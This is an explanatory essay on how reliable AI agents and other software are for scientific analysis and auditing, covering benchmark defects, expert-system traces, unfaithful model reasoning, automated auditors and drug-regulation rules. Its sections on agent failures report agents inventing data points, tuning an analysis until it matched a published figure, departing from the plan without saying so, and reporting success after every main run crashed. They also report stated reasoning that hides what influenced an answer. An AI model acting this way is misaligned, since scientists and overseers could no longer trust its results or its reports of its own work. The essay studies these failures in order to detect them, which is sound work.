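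Some agents also stop too early. In one AUTOMAT task, an agent correctly worked out that the simulation needed a structure with 161 atoms and that the supplied file had 159. It declared the task impossible after less than nine minutes, when it could have tried to build the missing structure. Another agent needed data files for three elements. The bromine file was version 1.4, so the agent looked for version 1.4 of the caesium and lead files, which did not exist, and reported that the files were unavailable. Failures like these waste time, but the user at least knows there is no result.

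**Wrong data** are harder to notice. Choosing the wrong records or the wrong scope was the most common silent error in DS-STAR's answers. Combining tables can also change which records are included. In one task, the agent had to match two top-five lists by rank, but its code paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and returned a well-formed table of 25 rows instead of five. In another, it joined two tables and kept only the years present in both, so one year disappeared without a warning.

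An agent can also invent data. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that had to read experimental measurements off a published graph. The agent captured some of the complex trends but ignored some points and made up others.

An agent that knows the published result can reproduce it using the wrong data. One AUTOMAT claim was that a model for predicting the phases of alloys was about 89% accurate within a certain temperature range. The agent did not know which of 35 columns held the temperature. It picked the wrong one, tried several ranges and kept the combination that came closest to the published figure, which gave 88.94%. The AI judge gave the attempt a 4, which counts as a success, although the agent had shown only that the model was about 89% accurate on some subset of the data.

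Other errors occur when a model uses a different method from the one requested. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics problem that specified an unusual version of a set of equations. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all replaced it with the textbook version without saying so. They used the requested version when the prompt repeated the equations at the step where the model had to program them. Laboratories with a non-standard procedure will probably have the same problem, since a model will have seen the standard one far more often.

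Even correct code can lead to an unsupported conclusion. Zhong and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra 36 claims from published studies of Alzheimer's disease, along with the records of about 5,000 people. Each model judged every claim three times, labeling it supported, contradicted or undetermined. When the researchers reran the models' code, it reproduced all the reported numbers. Yet each model agreed with the experts' verdict in 79 of 108 judgments, or 73%.

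Neither model labeled a claim contradicted when the experts considered it supported, or the reverse. All the disagreements were about whether the evidence was strong enough to decide. Opus 5.5's labels were too certain in 18 cases and too cautious in 11, while GPT-6 Astra's were too certain in 7 and too cautious in 22.

For example, six of 36 people with two early signs of the disease in their brain scans later developed dementia, compared with two of more than 340 people without them. The experts considered this enough to support the claim. GPT-6 Astra called it undetermined in all three runs because there were so few cases, although its own confidence interval ruled out there being no difference. For another claim, the association held up in only 68% of 2,000 random resamplings of the participants, so the experts called it undetermined. Opus 5.5 called it supported in all three runs. In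 one run it relied on 94% of its alternative analyses being significant, but those analyses all used the same participants, so they were not separate evidence.

### One silent error in numbers

In nine of the runs in Holtdirk and colleagues' study, the agent ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and entered the statistic W in the field for z. The test checks whether paired measurements, such as readings before and after a treatment, tend to differ in one direction. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and W is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences. The z value is the number of standard deviations between a result and the average expected by chance.

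The sample size was five and W was 15, the highest value possible (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5). If only chance is at work, W has

average = n(n + 1) / 4 = 7.5

standard deviation = √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1) / 24) = 3.71,

where n is the number of pairs. The correct z was therefore (15 − 7.5) / 3.71 = 2.02. The usual way to turn z into an effect size is to calculate a correlation, r = z/√n, and then d = 2r/√(1 − r²). With z = 2.02, r is 0.90 and d is 4.2. With z = 15, r would be 6.7, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The researchers' software returned a d of about 40,000. They had decided beforehand to review any value above 10, so they found the slip and excluded the runs.

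The same slip can also give a believable number. Suppose there are seven pairs, and every reading rises except the one with the smallest change. The ranks of the rises add to 27, and the rank of the single fall is 1. Some statistical software reports the smaller sum as W, which here is 1.

| | Five pairs, W = 15 | Seven pairs, W = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct z, ignoring its sign | 2.02 | 2.20 |
| Correct d | 4.2 | 3.0 |
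| d with W entered as z | about 40,000 | 0.8 |
| Caught by the limit of 10 | Yes | No |

In the second case, the p-value also changes, from about 0.03 to 0.32. A fairly clear effect becomes a result that most readers would take as no evidence of an effect, and nothing about that result looks odd.

Of the study's 6,300 runs, 20 exceeded the limit. That count includes only errors large enough to look absurd and doesn't show how many smaller ones passed.

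### What a successful run can hide

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, checked whether experiments that appeared to have worked had followed the plan. Their agent tried to reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning methods from a written plan that listed the required data, comparisons and measures. By the paper's criteria, 93% of the runs executed successfully, but only 13 of the 30 followed the plan throughout.

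| Departure from the plan | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Left some of the planned experiments out | 16 | Tested one of three versions of an image generator and skipped the method it was meant to beat |
| Changed the set-up without permission | 6 | Trained a text summarizer from scratch because the ready-trained version would not download |
| Left out or replaced an essential part | 5 | Tested a language model on different tasks from those in the plan |
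| Scaled the experiment down until the conclusion reversed | 4 | Found that a cut-down image model beat the full one |
| Saved the results under the wrong name | 2 | Gave a results file a non-standard name, so the checking program could not read it |

The worst case involved a method for training software to control movement. All nine runs of the main experiment crashed, but the agent still reported success based on a much simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart.

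Most of these departures began with a practical obstacle, such as too little memory, too little time or a failed download. The agent worked around the obstacle, and anyone who read only the final numbers would have missed the change. In the summarizer's case, the original paper was about what the ready-trained version could do, but the agent never tested that version. Its finding that the summarizer did worse than two older models is therefore not evidence against the paper.

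A calibration or a routine report needs far less computing than training a neural network, so agents would meet fewer of these obstacles in most laboratory work, though a file could still be missing or a library could fail to install. But the plan and the checks in this study were meant to prevent shortcuts, so an agent without them might take more. The last row of the table describes a clerical error, but both runs in it had also departed from the plan in other ways.

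### How many of the failures belong to the test?

Benchmarks mark some correct code as wrong. SciCode, a widely used test of scientific programming, has 65 test problems taken from real research, each divided into steps. By mid-2026 the best models had stalled at solving about 60% of the steps. Hu and colleagues checked every problem and found 263 defects, 192 of which could cause a correct answer to fail.

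The most common fault was that the test depended on a convention the problem never specified. One problem called for a standard matrix calculation in which the last operation is optional and changes only some signs. Both versions are valid, but the test accepted only one. Other tests required more precision than the computer's arithmetic can give, or one particular sequence of random numbers. In 33 cases the reference answer was wrong, for example because a formula had −2 where it needed +2.

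The researchers dropped one problem that had no single answer, corrected the other 64 and ran 12 models on both versions. All 12 scored much higher on the corrected version. The table shows the results for four of them. A problem counts as solved only if every step is right.

| Model | Steps correct, original | Steps correct, corrected | Problems solved, original | Problems solved, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
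| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 98% | 23% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59% | 90% | 23% | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 89% | 22% | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50% | 84% | 16% | 70% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the steps fell from 42% to under 2%, so the test caused about 96% of its apparent failures. The share was more than two thirds for each of the 12 models.

Even a small error rate per step adds up over a long analysis. The corrected problems average about 4.5 steps. If each step has a 98.3% chance of being right, independently of the others, all the steps in a problem will be right about 93% of the time (0.983^4.5), close to the 92% that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved. At the same rate, a 20-step analysis would be correct only about 71% of the time.

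The corrected scores may overstate how well the models do in everyday work. Many of the corrections added a detail that the original problem had left out, and a busy chemist's request may leave out the same sort of detail. The model would then make a valid choice that was not the one the chemist needed. The scores above also come from prompts that included an expert's explanation of the science. Without it, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 got 80% to 83% of the steps right, compared with 92% to 97% with it, and solved 52% to 66% of the problems. Only the people who made the corrections reviewed them.

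SciCode's defects do not show that other benchmarks are equally flawed. AUTOMAT's developers, for example, reviewed 96 candidate claims and removed 11. But a low score on any test with a single reference answer could partly reflect problems with that answer. Kohler and colleagues' finding that gaps in the papers caused the largest share of discrepancies supports this. Tests can also be too easy to pass, as the alloy example shows, and Hu and colleagues found eight defects of this kind in SciCode.

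### Errors in code written by people

Scientific software was unreliable long before language models wrote any of it. In the early 1990s, Les Hatton and Andy Roberts compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, which oil companies use to map underground rock layers. Independent teams had written the packages in Fortran from the same or similar published algorithms. Hatton and Roberts ran all nine on the same data with the same settings. The disagreement between the results grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code, even though the industry had better quality control than most. The differences were not random, so averaging the results would not have removed them.

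Hatton later used automatic tools to check a large collection of scientific and engineering programs for faults that can be detected without running the code. He found about 8 serious faults per 1,000 lines of C and about 12 per 1,000 lines of Fortran. Many such faults never affect a result, so these figures are not comparable to the benchmark error rates above.

A notorious human error led Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute in California to retract five papers in 2006 and 2007. The papers described the structures of proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes. A data-processing program inherited from another laboratory had swapped two columns of numbers, which reversed a sign and produced a mirror image of the correct map of the protein. The group built a plausible but wrong structure to fit that map, and repeated the error in each later structure it processed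 with the program. The first paper had appeared in 2001, and the mistake became clear only when a Swiss group published a conflicting structure of a related protein.

These cases do not show whether people or current models make more mistakes. Testing that would require giving both the same routine tasks with known answers. The closest comparison here, between Opus 4.7 and the human reanalysts, instead measured agreement with published papers.

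## Can an outsider check how a result was reached?

MYCIN, the Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, kept a record of every rule it tried during a consultation. A doctor could question it by typing WHY or HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives a sample session in which the program tries to identify a bacterium.

At question 15, MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the bacterium's category, and lists three facts it has already established: the bacterium is gram-negative (the result of a standard stain), rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). It then displays rule 37, under which those facts, together with an infection that was not caught in hospital, are strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's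 scale of certainty) that the bacterium belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

If the doctor types WHY again, the program displays the next goal. It needs the category because rule 3 uses it to identify the bacterium. The doctor then types HOW followed by the number of a fact. For the third fact, the program cites rule 27, which gave evidence of 0.8 that the bacterium is facultative and 0.2 that it lives without oxygen. For the stain, the program displays "You said so" and the number of the question.

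MYCIN could explain its reasoning because it worked by backward chaining and stored each consultation as a tree. Each point in the tree held a goal and the question or rules the program had used to pursue it. A doctor could use the WHY command to move up the tree and HOW to move down it. The tree also recorded which condition had made a rule fail, so a doctor could ask why the program had not reached a different conclusion. Every rule was built from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate a new rule into English without anyone writing an explanation for it.

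The expert system drew its explanation from the same rules that had produced the answer, so it could describe only the method it had used.

### What the trace left out

William Clancey, who had worked on these explanations, later tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His paper *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reports that the explanations could do little for a student. For example, one rule tells the program not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. A trace can show that this rule fired, but the rule does not contain the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knew the reason might accept stained teeth if no other drug would save the child, but the rule alone gives no basis for making that exception.

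MYCIN's strategy was also missing from the trace. The program tried the relevant rules in numerical order, and they were numbered in the order people had typed them in. A question about alcoholism might therefore come before one about steroids for no medical reason, even though the order looked like a medical judgment. In other cases the order did matter, because an expert had deliberately put one condition before another, but nobody had recorded why.

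Even the certainty values were hard to interpret. Clancey found that in rules about causes of disease, these values generally combined the probability of a cause with how harmful it would be to overlook it. An outsider who read 0.4 as a probability would misunderstand the rule.

William Swartout proposed a remedy in 1983 with XPLAIN, a system that wrote a program for adjusting doses of the heart drug digitalis. Swartout supplied medical facts, such as the fact that both digitalis and a high calcium level can disturb the heartbeat, and general principles, such as reducing a drug's dose when the patient has a condition that adds to one of its dangers. XPLAIN combined the two into a specific instruction to reduce the dose when calcium is high, and recorded how it did so. A user could then see the medical reason why calcium mattered. In 1985 Robert Neches, Swartout and Johanna Moore extended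 this approach in the Explainable Expert Systems project, which also let developers record the trade-offs behind a choice of method. They expected it to make maintenance easier too, since a developer could change a fact and generate the program again.

In the calibration example, the rule rejects readings above 0.81 because that is the reading of the strongest standard, but the rule does not include this reason. If the laboratory adds a stronger standard, someone who doesn't know the reason may leave the cutoff unchanged. Under the 1985 approach, the developer would instead record the principle that readings must not go beyond the strongest standard, and the system would derive the cutoff from it. A modern script can do much the same by calculating the cutoff from the standards, with a comment that explains why.

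But developers then had to extract even more knowledge from experts, who could not always provide it. Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. Almost all commercial tools for building expert systems offered only MYCIN's kind of trace.

### Can anyone read thousands of rules?

A chemist can work out everything the three dilution rules from the first section will do. XCON, Digital's program for configuring computers, had 6,200 rules by 1987, which makes about 19 million pairs of rules. Most pairs never affect each other, but a reader has to find out which ones do. In an early version, an average order took 1,056 rule firings, so an auditor who spent ten seconds on each would need about three hours to check the trace of one order.

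Reading rules one at a time can also be misleading. Clancey points out that some of MYCIN's rules looked like ordinary medical knowledge but were there mainly to control when other rules ran. An outsider could read every rule in a large system and still need to run it to find out how it would handle a new case. The trace remains useful for finding the cause of a particular wrong answer.

### What a language model leaves behind

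A language model computes its answer from billions of numerical weights, not from a list of rules that can be replayed. Nobody can yet fully explain how those weights led to a particular result, so an outsider who wants to check how it was reached has to rely on other records.

| Record | Where it comes from | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | The model writes it | The model's account of its method | Influences that the account leaves out |
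| Log of actions | The surrounding software saves it | Files opened, commands run, errors and abandoned attempts | Why the agent chose each step |
| Saved code | The model writes it and a computer runs it | The exact calculation behind the result | Earlier attempts and the reasons for choices |

A language model's stated reasoning looks the most like MYCIN's explanations, but the model generates it as text, and it need not match the calculation that produced the answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal calculations as it added 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one.

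Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often reasoning models fail to mention something that influenced their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

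Those hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. In August 2025, the evaluator METR ran similar tests with hints that the models had to work through in writing, and their reasoning almost always showed how they had used the hint. Written steps may therefore be a fairly good guide to how a model did a long calculation, but a poor guide to how it made a quick judgment, such as discarding one reading as an outlier. Newer models may behave differently. Users of commercial models often see only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out more.

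A log does not depend on the model's account of itself. The agent in the previous section reported success after all nine runs of its main experiment had crashed, and a log would show the crashes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues in which an AI auditor detected faults in research projects by other AI systems far better when it had the logs and code than when it had only the finished paper.

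### Why saved code is easier to audit than its author

A chemist can audit the calibration script without knowing how the model came to write it, because a computer executes a script the same way whoever or whatever wrote it. The chemist can compare the script's formula for the slope with a textbook, run it on the five standards and confirm that a reading of 0.51 gives 5 mg/L. The exception is a script that calls a language model for one of its steps, because the code then shows what the model received and returned but not how it got from one to the other.

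The final script also leaves out the analyses the agent tried and discarded. For example, the agent testing the alloy claim tried several temperature ranges. If it had saved a script with only the range it chose, the script would have looked like a straightforward test of the claim.

Discarded attempts change what a result means. Suppose an agent tests 20 unrelated quantities, none of which has a real effect, and counts a p-value below 0.05 as a discovery. The chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent saves only the script for a quantity that fell below the threshold, the code will be correct and the p-value will be accurate for that test alone. An auditor needs the agent's log to find out about the other 19 tests.

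### Hinsen's criteria

Some programs are much harder to check than others, even when the code is available. Konrad Hinsen, a biophysicist who studies how researchers use computers, describes five properties that affect whether independent experts can review scientific software (*Establishing trust in automated reasoning*, 2023).

The first property is whether the software is wide-spectrum, meaning that it serves many purposes, or situated, meaning that it was written for one particular use. The second is whether it is mature or experimental. The third is how far users can adapt it. Hinsen calls software convivial if users can readily change it themselves, and places proprietary software at the opposite end and open-source software in between. The fourth is whether it is transparent or opaque, and the fifth is how much other software it depends on. The table applies these properties to the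 two ways of doing the calibration.

| Property | A short calibration script | A commercial language model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | One task in one laboratory | Almost any task involving text |
| Maturity | New, but small enough to review | Frequently replaced by new versions |
| Users' control | A chemist who knows some Python can change it | The provider controls it |
| Transparency | A calculator can confirm the result | Opaque for many tasks |
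| Dependencies | Python and perhaps a few libraries | Specialized servers and their software |

Dependencies determine what the code does. Hinsen notes that the same Python script can give different results in versions 2 and 3 of the language because they divide whole numbers differently. In version 2, 5 / 2 gives 2, and in version 3 it gives 2.5. A reviewer who reads the script without knowing the version cannot tell which result it produced.

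The hardest programs to review are often specialized packages, such as those for simulating molecules. They are too large for one volunteer to check for a journal, and most have too few users to justify paying for an audit. Hinsen would prefer to break them into smaller pieces of code that each research group copies, adapts and understands, though he acknowledges that this would slow the development of new methods and that nobody has tried it.

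Software is transparent, in the strict sense used here, only if users can check that its results are correct, not just plausible. Transparency depends more on the task than on the program. For example, a sorting method may be hard to follow, but anyone can check that the new list is in order and has the same items as the old one. A laboratory could therefore let a language model sort a list without knowing how the model did it. To check a model's estimate of a concentration, the laboratory would need another way to measure the concentration.

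Hinsen (2026) argues in *Automating science* that because science requires transparency and language models are completely opaque, researchers can use them only where they can audit the results in some way. He considers software written entirely by a model incompatible with this requirement, except for pieces of code small enough for people to audit. He is undecided about software written partly with a model's help, and for now intends to look at it critically before adopting it. By his standard, researchers could use a saved calibration script, but usually not a model that reads every sample.

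### The reply that nobody reviews the other software either

Scientists already trust much software that no outsider has checked. *Science code manifesto* (Hinsen, 2011) quotes a 2011 exchange on a chemistry mailing list in which the chemist Sebastian Kozuch wondered whether a reviewer should have to spend a week studying a program's algorithms to check one kind of calculation. Kozuch was not much of a programmer, and most programs were black boxes to him whether or not their code was open. *Next Generation Peer Reviewing* (Hanselman, 2022) observes that peer reviewers rarely look at the software behind a paper.

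Hinsen acknowledges that almost no scientific software receives a thorough independent review and that few journals examine the code that authors submit. The *Journal of Open Source Software* reviews software, but it does not expect reviewers to judge whether the results are correct.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people may trust a procedure they cannot follow if it has given mostly good results in many applications, a view they call computational reliabilism. Hinsen accepts the argument for mature, widely used software, since only such software can build up a long enough record. A language model has plenty of users, but good results from one version are weaker evidence that its replacement is reliable. A laboratory that kept the same version and tested it on many known samples would have better grounds for trusting it.

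The reply shows that conventional software can be opaque too, and that a laboratory should not trust it merely because it is conventional. But if someone becomes suspicious of a result, they can still review code that nobody checked before. The chemists in Hawaii, for example, traced their conflicting NMR results to the order of a list of files. If a language model had averaged the peaks itself, they would have had no code to correct.

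### Can a second model repeat the work?

Few laboratories have enough experts to read every script. *AIRepr* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to reduce this reading. One language model, the analyst, describes its method and writes the code to carry it out. A second model, the inspector, receives the description without the code and writes its own program from it. If the two programs give the same result, the description is complete enough for a person to judge the method from it.

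The study paired each of five analysts with each of three inspectors and used 1,032 data-analysis tasks with known answers. With ordinary step-by-step prompts, analyses that the inspector could reproduce were right 64.4% of the time, against 53.5% for the others. An 11-point difference can help a laboratory decide which analyses to examine first, but it is far too small to justify skipping the examination.

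Written descriptions of a method can be unreliable. Of the descriptions that the inspector could not reproduce, about half left out something the code did, another third described a step differently from how the code carried it out, and 17% included steps or assumptions that were not in the code. A reader of one of these last descriptions might believe the analysis included a check that was never run.

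On 239 tasks from published research, GPT-4o's analyses were reproducible 43% of the time. The rate rose to 49% with a prompt to write a description that a person could follow without the code, and to 59% when the model could revise its work after a failed inspection.

An analysis can be fully described and still be wrong. On the same 239 tasks, o3-mini's analyses were reproducible 72% of the time after revision, slightly more often than the 67% for two experienced human analysts, who spent about 240 hours on the work. But no model got more than 36% of the answers right, while the human analysts got 67% right. So at least 36% of o3-mini's analyses were reproducible but wrong, judged by the benchmark's answers. Current models are much stronger, but two models with similar training could still make the same mistake.

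### Do people check better with a model's help?

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) divided 288 researchers at random into 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to rerun the code from a published social science study, look for errors in it and propose further tests of the findings. Some teams worked without AI and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. In the AI-led teams, people could not read the paper, code or data themselves and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

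| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the chosen results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could affect the study's claims, such as a mistake in constructing a key variable. The human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as the AI-assisted teams, a statistically significant difference. The AI-assisted teams found more minor errors, but that difference was not statistically significant. People may have read the code less carefully when they had an assistant, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

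The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% is badly out of date. It also reflects how awkward it was to pass files through a chat window, which a current agent can avoid by running the code directly. Newer models would probably narrow the gap in finding errors too, although people might check less with a better assistant. Brodeur and colleagues see a use for an automated first pass where human review costs too much. They report that reproducing one study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals.

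### How much does an automated auditor catch?

In November 2026, Dong tested a more recent arrangement called CrossAudit. It first runs fixed checks, such as whether every number in a report matches the file it came from. A language model then reads the work and flags any problem serious enough to block it. This model comes from a different company than the model that wrote the work.

The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged 11% of the faulty short general-purpose programs in a single reading. When it read each program eight times independently, 30% of the faulty programs were flagged at least once, but so were 16% of the correct ones. The faulty programs had already passed a set of visible tests, so they were harder to catch than average. Of 57 faulty programs that the first three groups of auditor models all missed, two other models judged that 44 failed on behaviour the task description left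 open.

On scientific code, the auditor's results depended heavily on how Dong described the task. When the auditor received the whole research problem, it flagged 88% of the faulty programs and 69% of the correct ones, sometimes on the grounds that a single step did not solve the whole problem. When the description focused on the step, those rates fell to 73% and 36%.

If a laboratory applied the second version to 100 scripts, ten of them wrong, the auditor would flag about seven of the wrong scripts and 32 of the correct ones. Staff would have to examine 39 scripts instead of 100, but three faulty scripts would pass, so an approved script would still have about a 4% or 5% chance of being faulty. The true rates are uncertain because Dong used SciCode's tests to decide which programs were faulty, and Hu and colleagues found many defects in those tests.

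Dong also planted faults in reports and data tables, where the fixed checks and the model could work side by side.

| Items | Number | Flagged by fixed checks | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with a number wrong in the same way everywhere | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Data tables with a planted fault | 140 | 92 | 65 |
| Reports with no planted fault | 74 | 0 | 12 |
| Data tables with no planted fault | 140 | 0 | 4 |

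In another 49 reports, the numbers disagreed with the results file or the log, and the fixed checks caught every one. But they could not catch a wrong number that was the same in the report, the results file and the log. The model usually caught these errors by calculating the result from the code. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of its 23 flags were based on wrong calculations. Of the 12 reports it flagged that had no planted fault, eight contained real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

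In the data tables, the fixed checks and the model together flagged 112 of the 140 faults. In one case, someone had changed a unit, and the model flagged that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, a fault that a short script can find by comparing every pair of rows.

The tools that run fixed checks also need to be checked. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes that a tool's result should count only if the tool has a documented meaning for its output, a record of validation, a version number and a known basis for trust, such as a formal proof or a calculation with stated tolerances. An agent using the tool must also be able to see its full output, including warnings. The framework recommends combining tools that rely on different kinds of evidence, but it treats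 their independence as an assumption, because separately developed programs can fail on the same cases.

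## What do drug regulators accept?

Drug regulators already accept the output of rule-based software in place of a laboratory test for whether an impurity in a medicine could cause mutations. Manufacturing leaves traces of starting materials, reagents and by-products in the finished drug, and a few of these may damage DNA and so cause cancer. The current guideline on finding and controlling them is ICH M7, *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023). ICH is an international council in which regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) labels its edition of the guideline as nonbinding recommendations.

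The usual laboratory test for mutagenicity is the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a chemical and counts the mutations. A drug may have hundreds of possible impurities, and a company might have to synthesize and purify each one before testing it. The ICH M7 guideline therefore allows companies to predict the result from the impurity's chemical structure (Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues, 2020, *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions*). The company runs two programs, one that applies experts' rules and one that finds statistical patterns in past test results. If neither predicts that the impurity is mutagenic, the company can conclude that it is not. An expert can overrule either program but has to give reasons.

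If the prediction is positive, the company can run the Ames test or keep the impurity below a strict limit. For drugs that people take for more than ten years, the limit is 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical extra cancer risk of 1 in 100,000. In a drug with a daily dose of 300 milligrams, that is five parts per million.

### One impurity, two programs

Derek Nexus and Sarah Nexus, both from the British software developer Lhasa Limited, are often used together. Derek is rule-based, and its version 6.0.1 contains 133 alerts for mutations in bacteria. Each alert describes a group of atoms that experts associate with mutations, along with exceptions and an explanation of the chemistry. Sarah is a statistical program that breaks molecules into fragments and learns from 9,882 tested compounds which fragments tend to accompany a positive Ames test. Lhasa then keeps the trained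 model fixed until the next release.

Foster, Fowkes and colleagues (2020), in *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*, describe how Lhasa's own staff used the two programs on compounds from a 2019 workshop. One compound was an aromatic amide, meaning that it had a nitrogen-containing amide group attached to a flat ring of carbon atoms. The ring also carried a bromine atom. The assessment went as follows:

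1. Derek matched the compound to its alert for aromatic amines and amides and predicted a positive result. According to the notes on the alert, the amide first turns into an amine, which then turns into a reactive particle that attacks DNA. The notes also list an exception for amines with certain groups that draw electrons away from the ring. The compound narrowly missed this exception.
2. Sarah predicted a negative result with a confidence score of 40%. Predictions with that score are right about 70% of the time.
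3. The combined prediction was positive, because a positive from either program counts.
4. The reviewers reasoned from Derek's notes that the compound would be dangerous only if its amine was. Sarah's training data included two close relatives of that amine, and both had tested negative in several strains of bacteria. The reviewers therefore overruled Derek.

The Ames test was negative, so they were right. They had used one program's explanation to decide which data to look for in the other.

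The reviewers rejected Sarah's prediction for another compound, which belonged to a class called N-methylols that can release formaldehyde. Derek had an alert for the class but rated the evidence as mixed, which Lhasa advises users to treat as positive. Sarah predicted a negative result with 58% confidence, a score at which its predictions are usually about 75% accurate. But its training data contained no N-methylols, so it had based the prediction on other parts of the molecule. The Ames test was positive, so a company that relied only on Sarah's confidence score would have cleared a mutagen.

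The workshop supplied 20 compounds, and the Ames test was suitable for 17 of them.

| 17 difficult compounds | Derek | Sarah | Combined | After expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Wrong | 9 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| No clear answer | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

These scores are low because the organizers picked compounds they expected to confuse the programs. On more ordinary sets, Derek and Sarah agree on 70% to 85% of compounds, and when they agree, they are right up to 90% of the time. The improvement after review is encouraging, but 17 compounds is a very small sample, and the reviewers worked for the company that sells the software. In two of their five mistakes, the reviewers cleared a mutagen.

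M7 gives no explicit role to language models. Programs used under it should meet validation principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose requirements include an unambiguous algorithm and a defined range of chemicals for which the predictions hold. A general-purpose language model would have trouble meeting either requirement. A company could still use one to search for similar compounds during the expert review, if the expert checked the data.

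### Rule-based programs change too

Six or seven years typically pass between a company's application to start human trials of a drug and its application to sell it. Software vendors release new versions about once a year, so a prediction made for the first application may be several versions old by the second. To measure how often predictions change between versions, Hasselgren and colleagues ran old and new versions of six programs, one rule-based and one statistical from each of three vendors, on 3,367 compounds that resembled drug impurities. None of the compounds had a known Ames result, so they could not tell whether the predictions had improved.

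For pairs of programs used as M7 recommends, predictions changed from negative to positive for an average of 2% of compounds between 2014 and 2018, and from positive to negative for 3.8%. At the 2% rate, a company with 200 impurities would find that about four it had previously cleared were now predicted positive. Other compounds moved into or out of an uncertain category. Most pairs gave the same result as before for more than 70% of compounds.

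The rule-based programs changed because their developers kept editing the rules. Derek had 88 alerts for bacterial mutations in 2012 and 133 in 2018. One new alert covered boronic acids, which chemists had not known to be mutagenic until researchers published test results. Another vendor, Leadscope, narrowed many of its alerts, and the number of compounds its rules flagged fell from 1,031 to 715 in four years.

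This is the maintenance that XCON needed, and rule-based programs change over time like any other software. But the changes arrive in numbered releases with notes on which classes of chemicals they affect, so a company can choose when to switch and can name the version behind each prediction. FDA reviewers use this information. They generally treat a prediction as valid for two years, and they seldom accept one from before M7 was completed in 2014. Hasselgren and colleagues, who came from drug companies, the FDA and the three vendors, concluded that companies need not rerun every prediction after every update, but should consider doing so before they apply to sell the drug.

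### The European draft on artificial intelligence

M7 concerns one kind of prediction. In July 2025, European regulators published a six-page draft, *Annex 22*, that would cover trained models throughout the manufacture of medicines. It would join the European Union's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which specify how companies must make and test drugs. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates. The draft applies to critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data.

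| Type of software | Treatment in critical uses |
|---|---|
| Explicitly programmed, such as a script or a set of written rules | Outside Annex 22 |
| Trained, then frozen, with identical output for identical input | Allowed if it meets the annex's requirements |
| Trained, and still learning during use | Should not be used |
| Trained, with output that may vary for identical input | Should not be used |
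| Large language models and other generative AI | Should not be used |

Explicitly programmed software falls under Annex 11, the existing annex on computerized systems, which the EU is also revising. Language models can still be used for non-critical work, as long as qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

The requirements for permitted models resemble those for a laboratory instrument. Suppose a company trains a model to spot cracked vials from photographs. Before testing it, the company would have to describe the images the model will receive, including rare types of crack, and set a passing score. If human inspectors currently catch 95% of cracked vials, the model would have to catch at least 95%. The company could not test the model on images used in training. During testing, the software would record which features of each image led to the decision,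 so that an expert could check that the model was responding to cracks and not, for instance, to the lighting. The company should also consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. After approval, the company would have to assess any change to the model, the camera or the vials, and monitor whether new images still resembled those in the test.

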